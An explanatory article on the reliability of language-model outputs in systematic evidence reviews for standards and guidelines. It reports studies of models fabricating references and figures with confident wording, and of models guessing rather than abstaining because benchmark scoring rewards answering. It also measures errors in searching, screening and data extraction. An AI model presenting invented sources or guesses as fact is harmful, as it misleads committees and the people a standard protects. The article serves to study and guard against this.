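# Reliability of language model outputs in systematic evidence review and synthesis for standards

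## How research evidence becomes a requirement in a standard

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or recommendations for others to follow. Here, the term covers technical standards for things like machines and communication networks, limits on noise or dust in workplaces, and clinical guidelines that advise doctors on treatment. The committee of experts that drafts a standard and agrees its text often needs facts that only research can supply, such as how loud a noise has to be before it damages hearing. The people who find the studies, judge them and draw a conclusion have begun to use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work. These programs can produce false statements that read exactly like true ones. The harm a false statement does depends on where it enters the work and what the committee bases on it.

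### Requirements, notes and bibliographies

In standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), "shall" marks a requirement, which is a checkable criterion that a product must meet before its maker can claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation. Notes only explain and bibliographies only list background works, so a maker can disregard both and still conform. A reference to another standard can be binding if the text makes its content compulsory, but research papers almost always appear in the bibliography. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives sets these drafting rules. Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2026) have reissued as their first fully common set of procedures, governs how the committees work.

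A false finding behind a requirement affects many more people than a bibliography entry for a nonexistent paper, which wastes the time of whoever looks for it. Manufacturers design to the requirement and laboratories test against it without ever seeing the study. Armstrong, Burdorf and colleagues (2018) note in *Scientific basis of ISO standards on biomechanical risk factors* that companies and regulators around the world often adopt ISO standards to decide what counts as acceptable practice in preventing injuries. The error can also last for years. Under the current rules, as the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) set them out, a standard carries a "stability date", before which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Between reviews, the committee may have no reason to reopen the evidence.

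### The steps of a systematic review

The most thorough way to gather research is a systematic review, in which reviewers find, select, appraise and combine studies by a method they have fixed in advance. An invented case will make the steps easier to follow. A committee is writing a standard for a cutting machine with a hinged guard. Opening the guard cuts the power, but the blade takes a quarter of a second to stop, so it has to sit far enough behind the guard that no hand can reach it in that time. The smallest safe distance is

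S = K × T

where T is the stopping time and K is the speed of the reaching hand. (Real machine-safety standards contain a formula of this shape, with further terms.) An engineer can measure T on the machine. K has to come from studies of people.

The reviewers first write a question narrow enough to determine which studies could answer it. Here they might ask what speed 95 in 100 adult workers stay below when reaching. They publish their plan before they look at results, since otherwise they could change the rules to include the studies they like. Then they search several databases and record the exact search terms so that others can repeat the search.

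Most of what a search returns is irrelevant, and reviewers screen it, on titles and abstracts to begin with and then on full texts. The scale of this can be seen in a review of automation tools by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*. They retrieved 11,226 records, removed 3,385 duplicates, rejected 7,499 of the remainder on title and abstract, read 342 articles in full and kept 208. Another 14 came from following up citations and searching outside the databases, which made 222. A study that a reviewer wrongly rejects at this stage disappears from everything that follows, so the usual advice is to have two people screen each record independently. (The abstract of this particular review describes two independent screeners. Its methods section describes one person for the titles and abstracts and another for the full texts,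 which would leave most of those 7,499 rejections resting on a single reading.)

The reviewers then extract data by copying defined items from each study into a table. For the guard, these would be the number of workers, the task, the speed and the measurement uncertainty. The reviewers also appraise each study for bias, which means checking whether its design could have pushed the result in one direction. For example, volunteers who know that a camera is filming their hands may well reach faster than they would at the end of a long shift.

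Synthesis is the step that turns the findings of several studies into one conclusion. Where the studies measured the same thing, reviewers can pool them in a meta-analysis, which in its simplest form is a weighted average:

pooled result = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Each yᵢ is one study's result and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of how far chance may have shifted it. Suppose one study measures a speed of 1.75 metres per second with a standard error of 0.05, and another measures 1.90 with a standard error of 0.10. Their weights are 400 and 100, so the second study counts for a quarter as much because its standard error is twice as large. The pooled speed is 1.78 metres per second. If studies measured different things, reviewers can't pool the results this way and have to describe in words how the findings fit together.

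Finally, reviewers judge the certainty of evidence, which means how far the studies, taken together, can be trusted to support the conclusion. They commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), grading the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. In GRADE's original form, randomised trials, where chance decides who receives a treatment, start at high, and observational studies, where researchers only record what happens, start at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies are at risk of bias, if their results disagree or are imprecise, if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished, or for indirectness, which is a difference between the people, setting or product in the studies and those the standard covers. They can raise the grade if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the known distortions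 would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

GRADE was developed around trials of treatments and fits workplace evidence less well. Researchers cannot ethically assign workers at random to a harmful exposure, so nearly all the evidence is observational and starts with a low rating. For this reason, the review *Work Exposures and Development of Cardiovascular Diseases* used the Navigation Guide, which starts observational studies at moderate. Even a formal review can end with modest certainty. *The prevalence of occupational exposure to ergonomic risk factors* (2020), a systematic review meant to inform estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization, found that risk of bias and indirectness limited the body of evidence. The guard committee would have a similar concern about indirectness if most of its hand-speed studies had filmed students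 in a laboratory.

A committee needs more than a grade for the evidence to write a requirement. According to the National Academies' *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), guidelines also rest on a comparison of benefits and harms and on value judgements about how much each matters, which panels have historically left unstated. Senerth, Whaley and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a framework to structure decision-making in environmental and occupational health*, used a systematic review and a Delphi study (repeated rounds of questions to a panel of experts) to structure this part of the work too. For the guard, a longer distance protects more hands but makes the machine bulkier, and workers may remove an awkward guard. Suppose the committee rounds 1.78 up to 1.8 metres per second and multiplies by 0.25 seconds to get 450 mm. It then writes "The guard shall be at least 450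 mm from the blade" into the draft, which goes out for comment and voting.

### Health guidelines and technical standards

Clinical guidelines usually follow a similar path. McMaster Health Forum gives the most widely accepted definition of a clinical guideline, from the US National Academy of Medicine, which includes a systematic review of the evidence. It adds that the experts on the panel are screened for conflicts of interest.

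Many technical standards are developed through a shorter process, in which the experts on the committee draw on what they know and the papers they have read, and argue until they agree. A systematic search of the literature is not among the six principles that ISO/IEC list for international standards, which are taken from the World Trade Organization: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

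Armstrong and colleagues criticized this route after comparing several ISO standards on physical strain at work with the way medical panels write guidelines. They concluded, from the little information about method in the published documents, that the standards did not rest on a systematic search and appraisal of the literature. One of their examples was ISO 11228-3, a 2007 standard on handling light loads at high frequency. It listed three detailed methods of assessing the risk to workers' arms and hands and gave OCRA as the preferred method, without comparing how consistently different observers scored the same job or how closely the scores correlated with injuries.

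OCRA's two inventors, Colombini and Occhipinti, who had sat on the working group, defended its choice in *Scientific basis of the OCRA method for risk assessment of biomechanical overload* (2018). They replied that the group had relied on a 2001 international consensus document that considered at least 14 methods. They added that OCRA was then the only method supported by several epidemiological studies, which covered more than 5,000 cases. These studies were cross-sectional, recording exposure and illness at the same time, so they are weak evidence of which came first. In their *Authors' response* (2018), Armstrong and colleagues objected that the inventors of one candidate method had helped to rank it. They also pointed out that the text had not been updated since it was drafted between 2000 and 2004.

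The two sides are close on the point that matters here, because the defence describes a reasoned choice by experts and does not claim that the working group carried out a systematic review. This is only one family of standards, though, and the line between health and engineering standards is not clear. WHO's standards for rehabilitation in emergency medical teams drew on both a 2014 systematic review and expert opinion, according to *Development and Implementation of the World Health Organization Emergency Medical Teams*. But *The standard of healthcare accreditation standards* found that the standards used to accredit health services had grown out of "learnt experience" and needed a verifiable method. The safety field is also getting its own manuals, such as the *Evidence Review and Synthesis Methods Guide* that Abreu Scherer, Hey and Kumah (2025) wrote for the Global Safety Evidence Centre.

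*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* explains that a systematic review lets outsiders see how the reviewers framed the question, searched for evidence and judged it, so when two reviews disagree, people can find out why. A committee that searches informally, working from memory and a folder of papers, leaves no such record, even if its members are excellent experts. Errors introduced by a person or a program are then harder to trace.

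### What a language model is and where it could enter

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions, summarise papers or fill in tables. The model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, not as documents, so when it names a study from memory, it is producing likely words and has not looked anything up.

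In retrieval, software searches a database or the web, adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt along with the question, and instructs the model to answer from them. The answer can then draw on papers newer than the model's training data, and a reader can check it against the passages. But the model still generates the answer by the same prediction process, and a paper that the search missed can appear only if the model reproduces it from training.

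Automating systematic reviews is attractive because it could save time. Harasgama and colleagues cite an estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks. Their scoping review, which maps the field without grading the quality of each study, covered 222 articles and found 65 distinct tools for automating some or all of the work, plus 25 open-source models and algorithms. Of the articles, 137 (61.7%) studied screening titles and abstracts, 58 (26.1%) data extraction and 42 (18.9%) searching. Older machine-learning programs, which sort records but cannot write, remained common for screening. General-purpose language models were used at every step and were the only kind of tool used for writing. Seventy articles studied OpenAI's GPT models or ChatGPT, and more than half of the 222 articles dated from 2024.

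These figures count studies of tools, not reviews that used them. Harasgama and colleagues suspect that the figures underestimate real use, because they could not include work that did not disclose it. Their database search also ended in February 2025, so it misses the models of the past year and a half. The gaps in what the studies measured are more serious for anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool. Only nine measured the screening work saved, only one was a randomised trial, and none compared the older programs with language models. Most of the tools were built for biomedical reviews, so a committee on machine guards would find little in these studies about its own kind of evidence.

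A language model could introduce errors at several stages of the guard committee's work. If someone asks it for studies of hand speed without retrieval, it may list a paper that doesn't exist. When it screens abstracts, it may reject the only study of experienced machine operators because the abstract uses the term "reach kinematics" instead of "hand speed". During synthesis, it may pool student volunteers with factory workers and report a single figure for "adults". When it drafts the clause, it may write "shall" where the committee, knowing the evidence was thin, would have written "should".

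Errors in data extraction can be harder to notice. Suppose the committee has only one good study, and its results table gives an average speed of 1.2 metres per second and, in the next row, the speed that 95 in 100 workers stay below, 1.8 metres per second. The model copies the first figure into the column meant for the second, so the formula yields 300 mm instead of 450 mm. A hand moving at 1.8 metres per second covers 300 mm in about 0.17 seconds and reaches the blade some 0.08 seconds before it stops. The study is real, the citation is correct, and the number 1.2 appears in the paper, so a committee member who checks only those things will find nothing wrong. A manufacturer who buys the published standard has even less to check, because the clause gives only a distance in millimetres.

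## What a fabricated output is and why models state it with confidence

A fabricated output is a statement that a language model presents as fact although nothing supports it. Most researchers call this a hallucination, but they define the term differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a plausible falsehood. An earlier framework by two of the same researchers, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, treats any statement that can occur in the kind of documents the model learned from as a fact, whether or not it is true. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces something absent from Wikipedia. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, ask whether the content has support under the rules of the task.

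Support is a more useful test than truth for a committee, because a review has to rest on evidence that others can look up. If reviewers tell a model to answer only from ten supplied studies and it adds a correct figure from somewhere else, the review still has no support for that figure.

### Five kinds of error

Different errors need different checks. The hypothetical examples below involve the cutting-machine guard, for which the committee needs to know how fast a hand can reach.

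| Error | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source: the cited work does not exist | A 2021 paper on hand speed in press operators that nobody ever wrote | Search several databases for the title and authors, then look through the journal issue |
| Misattributed source: a real work with wrong details, or credited with something it does not say | A real study of office workers, cited as a study of machine operators | Open the paper and find the passage |
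| Wrong extracted value: a figure that differs from the one the table calls for | The average speed in the column for the speed that 95 in 100 workers stay below | Have a second person extract the figure independently |
| Unsupported inference: a conclusion that does not follow from real, correctly reported sources | "Safe for all workers", from studies of student volunteers | Write down whom each study measured and compare that with the conclusion |
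| Omission of contrary evidence: a summary that leaves out studies pointing the other way | Three studies with speeds below 1.8 metres per second appear, and a fourth that measured 2.3 does not | Repeat the search and compare all eligible studies with those in the summary |

Searching for a cited paper by title takes a minute or two, but finding an omission can mean redoing a large part of the review, because every sentence in the summary may be true and every reference correct.

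The kind of error also determines the repair. Yu and colleagues distinguish unsupported premises, for which the checker has to return to the source, from invalid steps, which someone has to work out again. They also record whether later steps reuse the error. In one of their cases, a model had to find the remainder when a product of four numbers is divided by 33. It took the remainder of 1024 as 29 (it is 1), made three similar mistakes and multiplied the wrong numbers together. Its final answer was consistent with its working but wrong. If the guard committee finds a wrong hand speed in its table, it likewise has to recalculate the distance and correct every clause that uses it.

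People don't always agree on where an error is. When two members of the survey's laboratory independently labelled 48 worked solutions, their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### A garbled title and a true claim with a false citation

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. Searches of Google Scholar and DBLP, an index of computer science papers, found nothing. After a long manual search, the researchers found a paper by the same two authors at the same conference with a much longer title, which begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks". The work exists, so this is a misattributed source, though anyone who had checked only the two databases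 would have called it fabricated.

How researchers treat such cases changes the rates they report. Xu and colleagues' software checks only titles and rejects a reference if the best match falls below a similarity of about 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even when the volume or page numbers were wrong. They found no source for 35 of the 176 references that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them, or 20%. Another 22 references led to real works but had errors in the title, so a rule based strictly on titles could have rejected up to 57, or 32%.

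A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o attached a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, to 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. The checker therefore has to read the title on the page that opens.

Suppose a model correctly writes that 95 in 100 workers reach at less than 1.8 metres per second, but credits this to a paper that doesn't exist. Yu and colleagues distinguish factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it. They also use a third label, "unknown", for claims that the available evidence can't settle, because failing to find a source does not prove a claim false. The guard committee should treat the speed as unknown until somebody finds the real study. Deleting the reference but keeping the sentence would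 make matters worse by removing the only visible sign of a problem.

### Human slips and fraud

People made citation errors long before language models existed. Xu and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers in published papers, as well as citations to sources that did not exist. One of these studies estimated that authors copy a substantial share of their references from other papers without consulting the originals.

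A human slip usually starts from something real that a reader can often trace, whereas a fabricated source has no original behind it. For example, the abstract of Linardon and colleagues' own article gives the number of fully accurate references on body dysmorphic disorder as 20 out of 34, while the results section gives 10 out of 34. The rows of the table add up to 10, so the abstract is wrong. A program that read only the abstract would copy the 20, and a reviewer who checked the copy against the abstract would find no error.

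Fraud requires an intention to deceive. If a researcher made up the measurements in a published study of hand speed, a model that reported them accurately would commit none of the five errors, and the checks in the table would be unlikely to expose the fraud. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a model cannot lie in the ordinary sense, because a liar states what he believes to be false and a model has no beliefs about what is true. Yu and colleagues set aside the model's mental state and ask for evidence of strategic behaviour, for example from experiments that change the incentives. On their view, a false answer does not establish deception, even if the model repeats it. A person who knowingly leaves an invented reference in the draft, however, may be committing fraud.

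### Why training produces false statements

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples and feedback so that it gives useful answers. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that false statements arise in pretraining and survive post-training because of how developers grade models.

When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so other facts about a person don't help predict one. If the date wasn't in a model's training data, the model can do no better than assign equal probability to all 365 days of the year. That distribution represents the uncertainty correctly, but any single date chosen from it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The reader sees only the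 date, without the low probability the model assigned to it.

The general argument connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: mark an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

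err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"), and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the frequency of those statements in the training text. The researchers expect δ to be small after pretraining too, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the text better. If both terms are small and the classifier misjudges 10% of the test items, at least about 20% of the model's output is wrong.

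The factor of 2 arises because the classifier can fail in two ways, each of which concerns only one half of the test, so the test's error rate has to be doubled to give a share of the model's output. The classifier may accept an error, which means that the model gives this error a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. Or it may reject a valid statement that occurs in the training text. A calibrated model puts about as much probability below the threshold as the text does. Valid statements can account for only a small part of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

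The proof does not depend on how the model predicts words, and it assumes error-free training text. Real text contains many mistakes, which a model can also learn. But the proof does not show that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. It would imitate its training text poorly and have a large δ.

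For facts without a pattern, the researchers estimate a minimum error rate using an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

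That figure leaves out a correction for the amount of data. Besides δ, the full bound subtracts 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20% to about 8%; with a billion, it falls only to about 19%.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, which means saying that it does not know or that the evidence does not settle the question. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right improves the expected score. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for "I don't know".

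Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which must be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of

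0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is exactly t. With no penalty, the 60% guess is worth 0.6 points and guessing always pays.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that benchmarks are why fabrication persists. Yu and colleagues find broad support for the idea that rewards favour answering over abstaining. They add that no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would require training copies of one model under different reward rules and keeping everything else the same. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, so benchmarks are not the only cause.

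### Why the wording sounds certain

A model's sentence can sound more confident than the probability behind it warrants. Floridi and colleagues trace the confident tone to the text that models learn from. People writing explanations tend to use words like "because" and "therefore" and end with a most likely cause, and they seldom write only that they don't know. Models reproduce this form whether or not they have the facts to support it. Developers also train models to be helpful, which makes the tone even more confident.

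References are especially easy to imitate because they have a fixed format. Xu and colleagues found an imitation in a 2025 conference paper, which cites "Alex Brown and James Wilson" for an article called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Every part of the reference looks ordinary, but they could find no such article. A person who half remembers a paper would probably leave the volume number blank, but a language model can fill every field with something plausible.

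Post-training may also weaken any calibration the model had. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining. They contrast this with models that have been through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers and can make the probabilities match accuracy less closely. To judge whether a model's confidence indicates that it is right, a committee would have to compare that confidence with how often the model answers similar questions correctly.

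### How often models invent references

For their 2023 study *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, for short papers on 42 varied topics. They checked all 636 references in the 84 papers. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

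Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o in June 2025. For each of three mental disorders, they asked for two literature reviews, a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 references. Of the 176 references GPT-4o gave, 35 were fabricated and 64 were real but contained errors, most often in the DOI. The remaining 77, or 44%, were entirely correct.

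*GhostCite* reports a much larger test. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science and obtained 331,809 references they could check. The software found no matching title for half of them. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 had been correctly rejected. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14%, followed by GLM-4.5 at 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%. The rate was 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct.

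The rates for GPT-4 (18%), GPT-4o (20%) and GPT-5 (51%) are not directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI's models have got worse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote essays with references, while GPT-5 had to fill a list of fixed length, which leaves little room for abstaining. The counting rules also differ. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. The newest model they tested dates from September 2025, so their rates are also little evidence about models released since then.

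The differences between subjects are more useful to a committee. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, a heavily studied illness, against 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which are much less studied. On digital treatments for binge eating disorder, which have only about a dozen trials, it fabricated 11 of 24 references. The pattern has an exception, because the general review of body dysmorphic disorder had a higher rate than the specialised one. Each figure also comes from a single piece of text. In *GhostCite*, the average rate ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's model, the best overall, had rates of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another field.

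Kalai and colleagues' argument offers a likely reason. A paper's authors, year and page numbers are close to arbitrary facts. Thousands of documents repeat them for a famous paper, but the details of a study of hand speed in a small ergonomics journal may appear in the training text once or never. Neither citation study counted how often each paper occurred in the training text, so this remains an inference. It fits another finding by Xu and colleagues. When they repeated the same requests several times, real references tended to recur, especially well-known ones, while invented titles changed between runs. The rate of invalid references also rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, partly because the newest papers appeared after the models' training text ended.

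Asking a model whether a reference is real is not a reliable check. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge, and average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

### What retrieval cures and what it leaves

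Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, so the model can cite an obscure paper that was not in its training data. If the software accepts only references to documents that the search returned, and copies their details from the database, the reference list cannot include an invented paper. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination.

Letting a model search for sources does not prevent every error. When a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores better than declining to answer if the grading scheme doesn't penalize wrong answers. Search also doesn't correct miscalculations. A model with the right study in front of it can still take the average speed from the wrong row, or apply measurements of students to factory workers. Omissions may even become harder to notice. If the search returns five studies that agree and misses a sixth that doesn't,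 the committee receives an answer with five genuine references and no indication that a conflicting study exists.

Xu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of online search by running each model with and without it. The average rate of invalid references was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. ERNIE's rate fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. These numbers are poor evidence against search because the researchers switched it on through another company's service, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools, and turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time. A committee that uses a product with its own search can't estimate its risk from this comparison. Xu and colleagues still recommend tools that retrieve sources over those that generate references from memory.

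### Whether reasoning models fabricate more

Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and reliably finds the single D.

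Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are more factually accurate. Yu and colleagues' survey, an unpublished manuscript, covers 312 papers and company reports available by 30 August 2026, and some of the studies in it found more fabrication in reasoning models. In tests with long answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than the comparison models. Other work suggests that reasoning training can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. An early mistake also has more chances to spread in a long chain of steps.

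Other studies suggest the opposite. One compared the accuracy of paired, separately trained systems on two sets of factual questions. The reasoning model was more accurate than its counterpart on both sets in all four pairs where developers had trained it first on worked demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. In all three pairs where they had used reinforcement learning alone, it was less accurate on one of the sets, TriviaQA. In another study, letting the same model reason for longer helped it recall more facts, although reasoning chains that contained a wrong fact led to a wrong answer more often.

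In their survey, Yu and colleagues looked for a comparison that could settle whether improving a model's reasoning makes it less factually reliable. Such a comparison would have to change one thing, hold the rest of the system fixed, and show reasoning improving while factual reliability declined. None of the 58 sources they examined met this test. Some compared systems that differed in training data, rewards and methods all at once, while others kept the model fixed but did not separately measure its reasoning ability. Yu and colleagues caution that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

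A committee choosing between two products does not need to know which part of the training caused a difference between them, so it can usefully compare the complete products on the kind of question it needs answered. It should count both the errors each product makes and the questions it declines, since a model can look more reliable by answering fewer questions.

### Whether models reason at all

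Floridi and colleagues doubt that language models reason. They focus on abduction, the inference of a likely cause from an effect, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. That person can then look for other evidence, such as a sprinkler, and change her mind. They argue that a model produces the same explanation because many texts connect wet lawns with rain, and that it cannot test the explanation on its own. They describe such models as statistical at the core, with the appearance of abduction.

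Floridi and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. One is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems, and that small changes to a problem can make it fail. Another objection is that models without any experience of the physical world could imitate causal language only superficially. Floridi and colleagues respond that language contains enough information about causes for a model to answer many causal questions correctly. They also maintain that their argument applies to newer reasoning models, because these models produce their hidden intermediate steps by the same word prediction.

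Researchers on the other side hold that models build an internal picture of the world and draw limited inferences from it. They note, for instance, that larger models are better than smaller ones at answering questions that require combining two facts. Floridi and colleagues accept that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways but prefer to call this statistical inference. So part of the disagreement is about whether the word "reasoning" describes a result or the process behind it. Experiments can settle the other part, which is how well models handle problems unlike any in their training. On this question, the article relies heavily on failures of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are weak evidence of where current models fail.

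Floridi and colleagues advise letting models propose explanations and leaving the testing to people. The guard committee might ask a model why two studies of hand speed disagree, then check each suggestion against the papers. That would be sensible even if the sceptics were wrong, because Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing applies to any system, however well it reasons. Even a model that understood machine guards perfectly would have to guess or abstain if neither its training nor its search had supplied a value for hand speed.

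## Measured errors at each step of an evidence review

Invented references are the easiest errors to count, but researchers have also measured how often language models make mistakes when they write search terms, sort abstracts, fill in tables and judge studies. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025) is the broadest comparison with human work. Clark, Barton and colleagues searched five databases in January 2025 and found 19 peer-reviewed studies that gave people and a language model the same task.

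| Step | What counts as an error | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Relevant study not found | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening | Relevant record rejected | 0–29% | 10% |
| Screening | Irrelevant record kept | 1–83% | 28% |
| Data extraction | Item wrong or left out | 4–31% | 14% |
| Appraisal of bias | Judgement wrong or left out | 10–56% | 27% |

(The abstract of the review attaches the two screening ranges to the wrong labels. The figures here follow its table of results.)

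The table gives people an error rate of 0% at every step because the studies treated the human reviewers' answers, usually agreed between two reviewers, as correct. The models' error rates therefore show how often they disagreed with people. The studies tested versions of ChatGPT (up to GPT-4o), Claude, Bing AI and Perplexity from between 2023 and early 2025. Developers have since replaced these versions, so the differences between steps are a better guide to current products than the percentages are.

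### Searching

A database search usually consists of terms joined by AND and OR, and reviewers can spend days adjusting them. In one of the studies that Clark and colleagues include, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 112 such searches. These missed between 68% and 92% of the relevant studies, depending on the prompt. The searches were too narrow, so they also returned fewer irrelevant records. A reviewer had to read only 9 to 19 records to find a relevant one, compared with 35 for the human searches.

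In another test, people took 644 minutes to design their searches, Perplexity took 57 and ChatGPT took 5, but Perplexity missed 82% of the relevant studies and ChatGPT missed 95%. Clark and colleagues recommend against using these tools for searching, which is their firmest advice about any step. All three search studies date from 2023 and 2024. Many current products run several searches and read the results before answering. A committee could test one by asking it to find the studies included in a completed review.

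### Screening

Two measures describe how well a person or a program screens records:

sensitivity = relevant records kept / all relevant records

specificity = irrelevant records rejected / all irrelevant records

It is easy to raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse. A program that keeps every record has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Tran and colleagues tested two prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22,665 records from five reviews, 1,926 of them relevant. With a balanced prompt, the model missed 170 relevant records and kept 10,279 irrelevant ones, which gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 50%. With a more cautious prompt, it missed only 15 relevant records but kept 17,330 irrelevant ones, so people would still have had to read most of the records.

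Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two measures because relevant studies are rare. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo misclassified fewer than 1% of 16,669 records, but it rejected 8 of the 41 relevant ones.

A wrongly rejected study is also much harder to notice than a wrongly kept one. Suppose the search for hand-speed studies for the cutting-machine guard returns 2,000 records, 20 of them relevant, and a model screens them at the median error rates in the table. It keeps 18 relevant records and 554 irrelevant ones. The committee's reviewers will read those 554 in full and exclude them, which takes time but does not harm the standard. The two lost studies are among 1,428 rejected records, and someone would have to reread about 700 abstracts to find each one. The reviewers don't have much reason to try, since 18 studies seem like enough. If the two lost studies were the ones that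 measured the fastest workers, the committee would put the blade too close to the guard.

### Data extraction

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) gave three models the 36 studies behind five questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Each model had to extract 504 background items, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 outcome items, such as deaths. The researchers ran the task three times, and two people checked the output against data that the guideline's members had extracted.

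| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error | Outcome items consistent between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

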